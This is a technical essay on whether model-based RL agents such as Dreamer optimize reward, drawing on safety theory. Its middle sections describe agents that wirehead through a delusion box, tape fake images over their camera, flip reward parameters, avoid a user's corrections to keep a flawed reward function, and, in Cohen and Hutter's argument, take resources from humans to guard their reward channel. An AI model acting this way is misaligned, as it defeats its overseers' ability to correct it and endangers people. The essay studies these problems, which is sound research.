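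The network with no inputs keeps pulling left after the levers swap, and it changes slowly even when training resumes. This is because the slope of a two-option actor's expected reward contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the actor is undecided and about 0.01 when it picks one option 99 percent of the time. A firmly trained habit therefore starts to change about 25 times more slowly than an undecided one, and each new swap takes about as much training as the last.

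The recurrent network, which sees its past rewards, switches after a few failures because, on gwern's explanation, it has learned to weigh evidence that a swap has happened. Suppose the good lever pays three times in four and the bad one pays once in four, and the network has learned that there is a 1 percent chance that a swap has just occurred. An unpaid pull is three times as likely on the bad lever as on the good one, so each failure in a row triples the odds of a swap:

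$$\text{odds of a swap after } n \text{ failures} = \frac{1}{99}\times 3^n$$

The probability of a swap is 45 percent after four failures and 71 percent after five, so a network that weighed the evidence correctly would change levers after the fifth failure. This matches gwern's rough figure.

Experiments support the general phenomenon. *RL²* (2016) trained recurrent networks on randomly generated bandit problems, which are choices between levers with unknown payoffs. The networks received observations, actions, rewards and signals that an episode had ended, and they kept their memory from one episode to the next. On new problems they did nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast learning in the memory. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal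 agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared such networks with ideal agents that update their beliefs exactly, and found similarities in behaviour and computational structure.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, did not find this surprising. Commenting on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, he called it basic theory that an agent's policy must depend on its history when the agent cannot observe everything that matters. For example, an agent that doesn't know which lever gives a reward has to try the levers and remember the results.

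Shah's point also implies that the example works only if the rewards vary during training. If the left lever had always given the reward, a recurrent network could have earned the maximum through a simple habit of pulling it, and training would have given the network little reason to use its reward input. Turner similarly concedes in his essay that training across a broad range of tasks might repeatedly reinforce thinking about reward, because the tasks have reward in common, whereas it reinforces each task's own skills only in that task. A Dreamer agent that practises a single task with fixed rewards is far from meeting these conditions.

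Turner and gwern both appeal to evolution, and their points are compatible. Turner uses it to show that selecting for something need not produce agents that pursue it, and gwern uses it to show that a process without foresight can produce agents that plan, such as people who want to win at Go.

The recurrent network does more than repeat a habit, but it may not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so it never has to choose between getting reward and doing the task. An experimenter could create that choice by sending the network false reward readings. The network would probably follow them, since they are its only evidence about which lever is good.

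### Whether Dreamer's memory can do the same

Dreamer's memory takes in observations and past actions but no rewards. If a Dreamer agent faced the two levers with a blank screen, its latent state would be the same after a rewarded pull as after an unrewarded one, so the actor could not learn when to switch. If the levers swapped roles often enough in the recordings, the reward head would also predict about the same reward for each lever.

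Some newer agents replace Dreamer's recurrent network. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one version with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and another with a structured state-space model, which is designed for long sequences. These changes affect how much of the past the latent state can hold, but they don't help with the levers unless some trace of the reward reaches the memory.

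Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, made the necessary change. Their agent is a DreamerV3 that receives the reward and the time step as part of each observation. It plays several episodes in a row on the same hidden task, and its world model processes the whole series during training. Ordinary Dreamer trains on stretches of 64 steps from random starting points and discards what came before. These are some of their average returns, over four runs:

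| Task | Unmodified DreamerV3 | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Find one hidden goal on a half-circle | 241.1 | 242.2 |
| Find goals in six rooms, in order | 69.5 | 94.5 |
| Reach one hidden goal with a robot arm | 552.0 | 655.5 |
| Reach three hidden goals with a robot arm, in order | 183.6 | 325.0 |

In the robot-arm task with one goal, the two agents did about equally well in the first episode and MAMBA did better in the second and third, so it had evidently kept more of what it found out. But Rimon and colleagues changed both the inputs and the length of the training sequences, so the results don't show how much the reward input contributed. The near tie on the half-circle would be surprising if the unmodified agent had no information about reward.

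In gwern's recurrent network, REINFORCE trains both the memory and the choice of lever. In Dreamer and MAMBA, by contrast, the actor's updates do not change the world model, so the memory develops only through learning to predict. To predict the next reward in a lever problem with swaps, the world model would have to track which lever probably gives a reward. The actor could then learn in imagination to pull that lever, and a fifteen-step rollout is long enough to include five unrewarded pulls and a switch to another lever.

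Such an actor would come closer than an ordinary Dreamer actor to choosing by predicted reward, because the belief that guides it is a forecast of reward. Real rewards would also keep correcting the forecast. After a swap of the kind it had trained on, the agent would pull the wrong lever about five times and then switch, even with all its weights frozen.

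## The view from agent theory: delusion boxes and goals defined over a model

Turner and gwern disagree about what training produces in a network. Some theorists instead specify what an agent maximizes, assume that it is extremely good at maximizing it, and work out what it would do. Their conclusions are definite because these agents have no training history to dispute, but applying those conclusions to Dreamer takes some care.

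### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described an agent that can choose what it sees. Its environment has an inner part, which responds to actions in the usual way, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner part and the agent. At every step the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a small program, and the box runs that program on whatever the inner environment produces:

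$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the program, $a^e_t$ is the ordinary action, $o^e_t$ is what the inner environment sends, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

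The agent is a variant of AIXI, and it chooses by looking ahead:

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao), \qquad v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_{a} v(ha)$$

The history $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent gives probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ to observing $o$ next if it takes action $a$. Its utility function $u$ scores histories, and the weight $w$ sets how much a given future step counts. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. Ring and Orseau study what a perfect maximizer would do, so they don't assume that any computer could run this calculation. They compare four agents that differ only in $u$ and $w$.

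The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau also work out how sure of the box it has to be. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from acting honestly in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent could earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

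$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent gets 0.5 per step without overwriting its reward, this happens at a probability of two thirds, and if it gets 0.9, at about 91 percent. The agent overwrites only the reward part of its observation, so it still sees the world accurately. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who keeps the ability to reason.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Because the goal refers only to observations, the box can satisfy it by producing the right ones. If a convincing fake takes two steps and the real achievement takes ten, the agent prefers the fake when it puts the chance that the box works above $2^{2-10}$, or about 0.4 percent. This agent has to replace its observations to fake the goal, so it also stops seeing the real environment.

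The prediction-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input, also uses the delusion box, programming it to output something monotonous. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as its observations rule out more of the environments it had considered possible, and the output of a program it wrote itself rules out very few. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use the box consistently. They show this for a version that already knows its environment, but only expect the learning version to behave the same way.

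Suppose the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case with two possible programs, the reward-seeking agent becomes equivalent to an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the delusion box already guarantees maximum reward and only a change to the agent's own program could reduce it.

### Moving the goal inside the model

In the three agents that use the box, utility depends on the agent's inputs. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed in 2012 to define utility over the agent's model of the environment instead. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he illustrates the idea with his own case. Using his model of the world, he predicts that becoming a meth addict would lead him to stop valuing his health and his wife. He values them now, so he considers that future bad, however pleasant it would feel.

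Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the two kinds of agent side by side as formulas:

$$V^{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r, \qquad V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

$B$ is the agent's belief about which state $s$ follows its action and which reward $r$ it receives there. Suppose a chess agent has a 60 percent chance of winning if it plays on, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. It could instead tamper with its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1, but it would forfeit the game. Under the formula on the left, playing on is worth 0.2 and tampering is worth 1. Under the formula on the right, playing on is still worth 0.2, but tampering is worth −1 because a rigged sensor doesn't change the board. Everitt and Hutter compare the reward agent to people who would enter Nozick's experience machine and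 the utility agent to people who would refuse.

Hibbard's proposal has two weak points, and both matter for Dreamer. First, the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard acknowledges this with the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Second, someone has to write a $u$ that works on the agent's internal representation of the state. Everitt and Hutter point out that this may be very hard when the representation is inside a neural network and the designers can't read it.

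Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that learns $u$ from reward, so that nobody has to write it. The agent starts out uncertain which utility function is the true one and treats each reward as evidence. If it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the candidates with $u(s) = r$. Their average value at $s$ is therefore $r$, so the agent's value function reduces to $V^{\text{RL}}$ and it has the same incentive to rig the sensor as an agent that simply maximizes reward.

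Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent keeps two distributions over rewards. $B(r \mid s)$ predicts the reward it will receive, and $C(r \mid s)$ predicts the reward it would receive if the signal came from the true utility function. It may take an action only if the two agree in every state the action might lead to. Suppose a chess agent can receive −1, 0 or 1 and doesn't yet know which positions are good. Under $C$, a reward of 1 has probability one third. If the agent rigs its sensor to always give 1, that reward has probability 1 under $B$. The two disagree, so the agent may not rig the sensor, even though nobody defined rigging for it. They leave open how to specify $C$ reliably.

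### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest treatment. It separately covers two forms of reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with either the reward function (the program that computes the reward) or that program's inputs.

Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine the reward:

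$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But each number has its own tile on the grid, and stepping on that tile flips the number's sign. An ordinary reward maximizer does best by setting both numbers to +1 and then collecting both diamonds and rocks.

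To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues take up an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 and call it current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. A future in which rocks have become valuable then earns nothing extra, because the present function still counts rocks as −1. (A later method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, applies a similar test to an agent's own training updates.)

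If such an agent foresees that a changed reward function will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the present one, even if it is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues add a user to the grid who corrects the numbers whenever the agent passes. The numbers start out wrong, so that the agent is rewarded for gathering rocks. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and ends up gathering diamonds.

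These results require the reward function to be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also require its score to depend on the state of the world and not on the reward numbers themselves.

An agent that scores futures with its present reward function can still tamper with the information that function receives. In a second version of the grid, the reward function receives only the four squares nearest the agent in one direction, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The pictures move with it, so it can fill the view with fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward. The tomato-watering gridworld, another small test environment, allows a similar trick.

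Everitt and colleagues answer this with a version of Hibbard's idea in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input. A belief state summarizes everything the agent has observed and done, and could be the internal state of a recurrent network, for example. An agent that remembers sticking pictures on its lens can still represent where the real diamonds are. It has some reason to do so, because sticking on a fifth picture clears the lens and brings the real grid back into view. But they warn that if the reward function gives the wrong reward for some belief states, the agent may learn to enter those states.

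### Rewards that fit two explanations

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a bleaker conclusion in 2022. Cohen and Hutter summarize the argument in The Conversation, where they imagine a device that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. Cohen says in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, that the example assumes away the problem of measuring how good the world is. Some physical system still has to carry the number to the agent.

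All the agent's past rewards fit two explanations. Either reward equals the number on the display, or it equals the number that reaches the camera. In terms of probability, with $D$ for the record so far,

$$\frac{P(\text{camera} \mid D)}{P(\text{display} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{display})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{camera})}{P(D \mid \text{display})}$$

As long as nothing comes between the display and the camera, both explanations predict the same rewards, so the last factor is 1 and more recordings would not change the odds. The agent therefore favours whichever explanation it initially leaned towards. Cohen and Hutter think an agent without strong innate convictions about such details should take both seriously.

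A rational agent could test the display explanation by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the explanation is true, the paper makes no difference to the reward, and the agent has lost only a moment. When the agent tries it, the reward matches the paper, which rules out the display explanation. From then on, the agent works to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. It could always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids or people, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave too little energy for humans to survive. This resembles Ring and Orseau's finding about survival, although here the agent protects its camera instead of its code.

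The argument rests on the explicit assumptions that the agent can interfere with its own feedback, is willing and able to run the test, and is capable enough to beat humans in a contest for resources. The part that matters most for Dreamer needs none of these assumptions. Neither an advanced agent nor a small regression network can determine from the recordings which explanation is right.

### What kind of agent Dreamer's training aims at

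On paper, Dreamer's training follows the advice of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues surprisingly closely. Predicted reward is a function of the latent state and not of an incoming signal, and the present reward head scores every imagined future. Everitt and colleagues give pseudo-code for an agent that combines belief-based reward with current-RF optimization. Its objective is on the left below, and the Dreamer actor's is on the right:

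$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i>t} R(B_i;\, \theta_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{\tau \ge t} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, \hat r(s_\tau)\Big]$$

$B_i$ is a future belief state and $\theta_t$ is the agent's current reward function. Apart from the discount, the two sums have the same form.

This protects Dreamer in one respect, because imagined practice gives the actor no incentive to tamper with its own reward head. Suppose a robot could reach the computer that stores its reward head and edit the weights so that every state scored 100. An imagined rollout that ended in this edit would get no credit for it, because the unedited head would score the state. The recorded environment reward wouldn't change either, since the recordings don't include the head's output.

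The environment's reward process has no such protection, because the head learns from the rewards that process sends. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, suppose the reward starts out right and the recordings include a few occasions when the agent stepped on the tiles and then pushed something into the goal area. If the latent state keeps track of the flips, the head predicts the recorded reward best by learning the full formula, with the two reward numbers as ordinary features of the state. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, such a head predicts 1 − 2 = −1 if nobody has touched the tiles and 3 if both numbers are +1. Imagination then trains the actor to step on the tile for rocks first. The head is "current", as Schmidhuber's idea requires, but it breaks the condition that the score must not depend on the reward numbers, so Dreamer ends up with the objective of the ordinary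 reward maximizer.

If nobody in the recordings ever stepped on the tiles, a reward head that counts diamonds and subtracts rocks fits the data equally well, and an actor trained on it gains nothing by flipping a tile. Which of these heads Dreamer learns depends on its experience and, where that experience doesn't distinguish them, on how the network generalizes. Cohen's agent faces the same problem, but it represents both explanations and can weigh them against each other. Dreamer's reward head is a single fitted function, so it learns one explanation or some mixture, and nothing in the system records that both were possible.

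A reward head that has learned to predict the intended event stays accurate until somebody interferes with the reward signal. The recorded rewards then follow the altered signal, and training moves the head towards it. No recording could move the head from predicting the signal to predicting the intended event, because the received reward is its only label. Everitt and Hutter's remedy would need a separate estimate of what the reward should be, to compare with the head's prediction, and Dreamer doesn't have one.

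Freezing the reward head before any tampering occurs would keep it from learning tampered rewards and make Dreamer a truer case of current-RF optimization. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can encode the same belief differently, so that one represents 90 percent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to one encoding would then favour the opposite behaviour under the other. Dreamer's latent states shift as the world model keeps learning, so a frozen head would gradually become inaccurate. Training the head along with the encoder solves this, but the head then learns from whatever reward arrives, including tampered reward.

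### Two different boxes

Dreamer trains its actor on states that a network generates, but this differs from putting the actor in a delusion box.

The world model is a box in which the designers train the actor. The actor did not choose to enter it and can't reprogram it, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent writes the box's program itself. The designers also want the box to resemble the world, and with online training they keep correcting it with new recordings. It can still mislead the actor, as David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found when an agent learned to exploit flaws in its simulated game. But an actor that exploits such a flaw has found a mistake in the simulation, and it hasn't chosen an illusion over the truth, because it has access only to the simulation during imagined training.

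The other kind of box is an object or trick in the real environment, such as a picture taped to the lens, that changes what reaches the agent's sensors. It affects the agent when the actor acts in the real environment, because the encoder turns the altered observation into a latent state that the reward head would score highly. Of the two kinds, this one corresponds to Ring and Orseau's construction.

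Their agent receives the reward as part of its observation, so one program can falsify both. Dreamer stores the two separately, and its encoder usually doesn't take the reward as an input. It therefore matters which of them the box alters. Take Turner's robot that puts trash in a can, and suppose that it can find a photograph of trash in a can and stand in front of it:

| What the box alters | Predicted reward | Recorded reward | What the new recording teaches the reward head |
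|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's view, while a trainer watches the real can and presses the button | High | Zero | To predict less there |
| The robot's view, when a program computes the reward from that same view | High | High | That its prediction was right |
| Only the reward number, for instance by holding the button down | As before | High | To predict more there, if the latent state shows that the button is down |

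The first row is an ordinary model error, which online training tends to correct, but the correction may be imperfect. If the encoder gives the photograph and the real can the same latent state, the head has to make the same prediction for both, and the average minimizes the squared-error loss. With equally many recordings of each, the head would predict 0.5 for both, so the robot would also undervalue real trash in a real can until the encoder learned to separate them.

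The lower two rows are reward tampering. The middle row is the closest match to Cohen's camera, and it is common in practice because computing reward from the agent's own camera saves the designers a second instrument. Ring and Orseau note that when the agent and reward function share an observation, faking it deprives the agent of information it may need, which discourages tampering. Everitt and colleagues add that this deterrent disappears if the two use different observations, because the agent can then fool the reward function without losing that information.

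### What the actor can't know about the box

Ring and Orseau's agents use the delusion box because they know about it. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and assigns a high enough probability to a box existing for the argument to work. The condition $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$ comes from comparing two plans that the agent understands. A Dreamer actor doesn't estimate such a probability or compare such plans. As with Turner's button, it learns to use a box only if the world model predicts what using it does and the reward head scores the result highly.

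The theoretical agents can also choose any program as an action, so the best possible delusion is always one step away. An actor in Minecraft chooses movements and mouse clicks, and a robot chooses motor commands. Building a delusion box from these may take hundreds of steps, while an imagined rollout lasts about fifteen. If the box took 200 steps to build, only rollouts that began near the end would reach the predicted reward. The critic would then have to pass the value back through more than a dozen rollout lengths of unfinished work, and each stretch would need starting states that the agent had really been in. It would be much easier for Dreamer to learn to use a picture already hanging on the wall as a delusion box than to learn to make one.

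The agents also differ in when they plan. AIXI and its relatives plan at each decision, as PlaNet does, while Dreamer's actor is what the survey *World Models* (2026) calls a reactive policy. If PlaNet came across a delusion box and its model correctly predicted the box's effect, its next search could choose to use the box. A trained Dreamer actor would respond to the same box with the habits it already had. It might ignore the box even if its reward head would predict the maximum reward for using it, because the actor had not yet been trained on imagined rollouts that included using the box.

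For the same reason, the actor doesn't carry out Cohen's experiment with the piece of paper. That test is worthwhile for Cohen's agent because it is uncertain between two explanations and expects the result to be useful later. Dreamer's actor has a small bonus for varied actions, which makes accidents possible, but nothing in its objective rewards finding out where its reward comes from, so the ambiguity in the recordings can last indefinitely. This makes it safer than Cohen's agent until an accident happens. After that, training updates take the place of the reasoning in his story. One recorded accident gives the reward head a label, the actor practices many times in imagination, and it can end up guarding the camera without ever considering which explanation was true.

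Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it acts, since tampering can occur only when the actions that optimize reward take place in the environment that computes it. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to offline training but leave the details open. Dreamer 4 is a good test of what might carry over. Hafner and colleagues improve its policy purely inside the world model, so the policy can't produce a tampered recording while it learns. Any tampering it picked up would have to come from what the human players did in the recorded games or from the model's extrapolation. But no new recording arrives to correct the error in the table's first row, so the reward model keeps whichever explanation it learned.

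Dreamer 4's policy update uses only the sign of the difference between the imagined return and the value estimate, so a state that the reward model greatly overrates reinforces the actions leading to it no more, per sample, than one it overrates slightly. The size matters a great deal for Ring and Orseau's agent, which compares the reward it could fake with the reward it could earn. A modest overestimate that occurs in most imagined rollouts would affect the Dreamer 4 policy more than a perfect delusion that almost never occurs in them.

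## The view that the gap is ordinary model error

When an actor does well in imagination and badly in the environment, most people who build model-based agents think of model error rather than delusion boxes, and they try to improve the world model. On this view it makes little difference whether the actor aims at predicted reward or only repeats what training reinforced. If predicted return is close to real return for every policy the actor could learn, an actor with a high predicted return will also have a high real return.

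Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms in the field follow this reasoning. They train the model to predict accurately and then search for the actions that earn the most reward in it. The usual justification is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 and which bounds the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return in the real environment.

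### How prediction errors add up

For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original lemma as

$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the discounted return of policy π in the real environment and $\hat V^\pi$ is its return in the model. $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in expected reward at any state. $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, and is about 333 at DreamerV3's discount of 0.997.

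The lemma multiplies reward error by the horizon and dynamics error by the horizon squared. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore describes reward error as "not severe" next to dynamics error and drops it from the next theorem. At Dreamer's discount, a reward head that is off by 0.005 everywhere can change the return by at most 1.7, out of a maximum of 333. If the dynamics predictor puts 0.5% of its probability on wrong next states, the lemma's bound on the gap is 554, which exceeds the maximum return and so doesn't constrain the gap.

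Lobel and Parr found the exact worst case. The original lemma counts newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the model has misplaced all of it. Their version accounts for how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. In the example, it limits the gap to 208, which is a real limit but a weak one for so small an error.

They also limit how much real return an agent can lose by training in the model. Let *G* be the largest difference between predicted and real return for any policy. The policy that is best in the model then earns at most 2*G* less in the real environment than the truly best policy, because the model can undervalue the truly best policy by up to *G* and overvalue the one that looked best by up to *G*. This is the strongest formal support for the ordinary-error view, because it assumes nothing about what goes on inside the policy.

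### The lemma for a learned reward model

*On Training in Imagination* adapts this kind of result to agents whose reward model is learned too. Its Lemma 1 assumes deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, and states that

$$\big|J(\pi,\mathcal M) - J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma k L_r}{1-\gamma k L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rew}}\right), \qquad k = 1 + L_\pi$$

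- $J(\pi,\mathcal M)$ is the discounted return of policy π in the real environment, and $J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M})$ is its return under the learned dynamics and learned reward.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest error in predicted reward at any state and action, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between the predicted next state and the real one.
- $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the sensitivities (Lipschitz constants) of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. If $L_f$ is 0.7, two situations that differ by 1 lead to next states that differ by at most 0.7.

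The proof follows two trajectories from the same starting state, one real and one predicted. After one step they differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. At the next step the dynamics can multiply that difference by $kL_f$, where $k$ is more than 1 because the policy acts differently in a slightly different state, and the model then adds up to another $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The distance between the states leads to a difference in reward, which depends on how sensitive the reward is to the state. The reward model also adds its own error at every step.

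With γ = 0.9, $L_f$ = 0.7, $L_\pi$ = 0.2 and $L_r$ = 1, the lemma multiplies reward error by 10 and dynamics error by about 44. If $L_f$ rises to 0.85, the multiplier on dynamics error becomes about 132.

The lemma holds only if $\gamma k L_f$ is below 1, and Timor and colleagues leave the other case open. At Dreamer's discount, the condition allows the environment and policy together to magnify a small difference by at most about 0.3 percent per step. Many tasks break this condition. For example, a robot one centimetre from the edge of a table and a robot one centimetre past it soon end up in very different places.

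Timor and colleagues recommend learning representations with low sensitivities, which tighten the bound as long as they don't also raise the prediction error. Their proof uses the sensitivities of the real dynamics and reward, which a designer usually can't change. But the argument also works with the real and learned functions exchanged, and the bound then uses the sensitivities of the learned networks.

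### How loose the bound is, and how fast the errors fall

Timor and colleagues tested the lemma on 525 small control problems, each with a known environment, a fixed policy and a deliberately perturbed model. The real gap never exceeded the bound. This is expected of a theorem, particularly on the 150 synthetic problems, which they built to satisfy its assumptions. The other 375 came from a standard family in control theory, in which the reward's sensitivity is limited only within a bounded region.

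The bound was usually much larger than the real gap, by a factor of about 65 at the median over all the problems and about 286 at the median over the synthetic ones. The gap reached 99.9 percent of the bound in the tightest cases, so a better general formula is unlikely, but a designer can't use this one to estimate how much reward a particular agent will lose. A rule derived from the lemma for dividing a budget between dynamics data and reward data overstated the right ratio by a factor of nearly 2,000 when it used worst-case sensitivities.

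If the remedy is a better model, it matters how quickly each kind of error falls with more data. Timor and colleagues measured this in one artificial environment, whose dynamics and reward came from fixed random networks. They trained a separate network for each on between 2,000 and 200,000 samples and fitted these curves to the mean squared errors:

$$\text{dynamics error} = 0.34\,N^{-0.11}, \qquad \text{reward error} = 90.4\,N^{-0.96}$$

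The exponents differ by a factor of about nine. With ten times as much data, the reward error fell by a factor of about nine, but the dynamics error fell by only 22 percent.

If this held generally, it would support the ordinary-error view against the gradient argument. Extra imagined rollouts can't remove a reward head's bias, but extra recordings would remove it quickly, leaving the dynamics as the lasting problem. There are several reasons not to generalize, though. The reward was a single number and the next state had twelve, and Timor and colleagues say the ratio depends on such choices. The environment also squashed each next state into the range from −1 to 1, while the network learning the dynamics had no such final step, which may explain some of its slow progress. In Timor and colleagues' control-theory problems, the reward and dynamics errors fell at about the same rate.

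They averaged the error over situations that a reference policy produced, but the lemma uses the worst error anywhere. A reward head can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about one kind of gravel. In Minecraft, the diamond reward matters most, but a long recording may contain very few examples of it.

### When a more accurate model doesn't help

Better predictions do not reliably produce better policies. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nathan Lambert and others, which found that a model's accuracy often did not correlate with the return of the policy trained on it. Lambert and his co-authors attributed this to "objective mismatch", meaning that the model learns to fit the recorded transitions while the policy learns to maximize return. The model's loss therefore doesn't distinguish errors that would mislead the policy from errors that wouldn't. For example, misplacing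 a cloud may add as much to the loss as misplacing a wall beside the goal.

A version of the simulation lemma that Wei and colleagues quote shows another weakness in this view. It splits the gap into the model's error on the recorded data and the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and it gives the distance twice the weight. Optimization tends to increase that distance. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a policy optimized in a learned model usually fails because it visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

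Many researchers have responded by changing what the model learns. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 such papers, and the largest group looks for models that estimate value correctly, whether or not they predict every detail. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from the model's learning objective because the simulation bounds can't be tightened any further. In robotics, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends judging a learned environment partly by whether it preserves the ranking of policies.

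### Exploitation as a reversed preference

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this concern with ranking into a definition. Two transition models $T$ (the real dynamics, say) and $T'$ (the learned ones) are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

where $J_T(\pi)$ is the return of π under dynamics $T$. In other words, π is really the better policy, but π′ looks better in the model.

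Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe a maze that makes a good example. The goal is seven steps away by the corridor and three steps away through a wall that the model wrongly treats as open. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.9 per step, the two routes are worth:

| Policy | Return in the real maze | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 0.48 | 0.48 |
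| Walk into the wall | 0 | 0.73 |

The paper's main theorem states that such reversals exist, making a pair of models exploitable, on any set of policies that contains an "open subset", meaning some policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities. The theorem excludes pairs in which every policy earns the same in one of the models or the two models rank all policies identically.

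The proof compares two gradients, the directions that most increase real return and predicted return. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and at its current setting the real gradient is (1, 0) and the model's is (1, 0.1), so they differ by about 6 degrees. A small change in the direction (0.05, −1) raises the real return at a rate of 0.05 and lowers the predicted return at the same rate. The policies a small step forward and a small step back along that direction are therefore a reversed pair, since the first has the higher real return and the second has the higher predicted return.

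The only exception is when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction throughout the open subset. A policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the gradients align on a small region, they align everywhere. Both models then rank all policies identically, which is one of the excluded cases.

The theorem still applies if we consider only the policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance, or only the nearly deterministic policies.

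The theorem may not strictly cover Dreamer's actor. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an actor network with far fewer parameters than there are situations can't make every small change to its policy. But the two-gradient argument also applies to the network's parameters. Unless the gradients of real and predicted reward point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the actor raises one reward and lowers the other.

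The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, which is much weaker than showing that training will go wrong. In the example, an actor that followed the model's gradient (1, 0.1) would improve real return at almost the best possible rate. An update lowers real return only when the model's gradient and the real one differ by more than 90 degrees, as they did for the two-option actor.

### Finite sets of policies

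The definition of exploitation copies one for reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022, in which the dynamics stay fixed and two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. They also showed that reward hacking can be avoided when the list of policies is finite, by constructing a reward function that differs from a given one without reversing any of its preferences. The construction gradually changes the original reward function into its negative. Every preference has reversed by the end, so a first pair of unequal policies must tie along the way. The reward function at that point treats the two policies as equal but has not yet reversed any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needed to prevent all the policies from tying at once.

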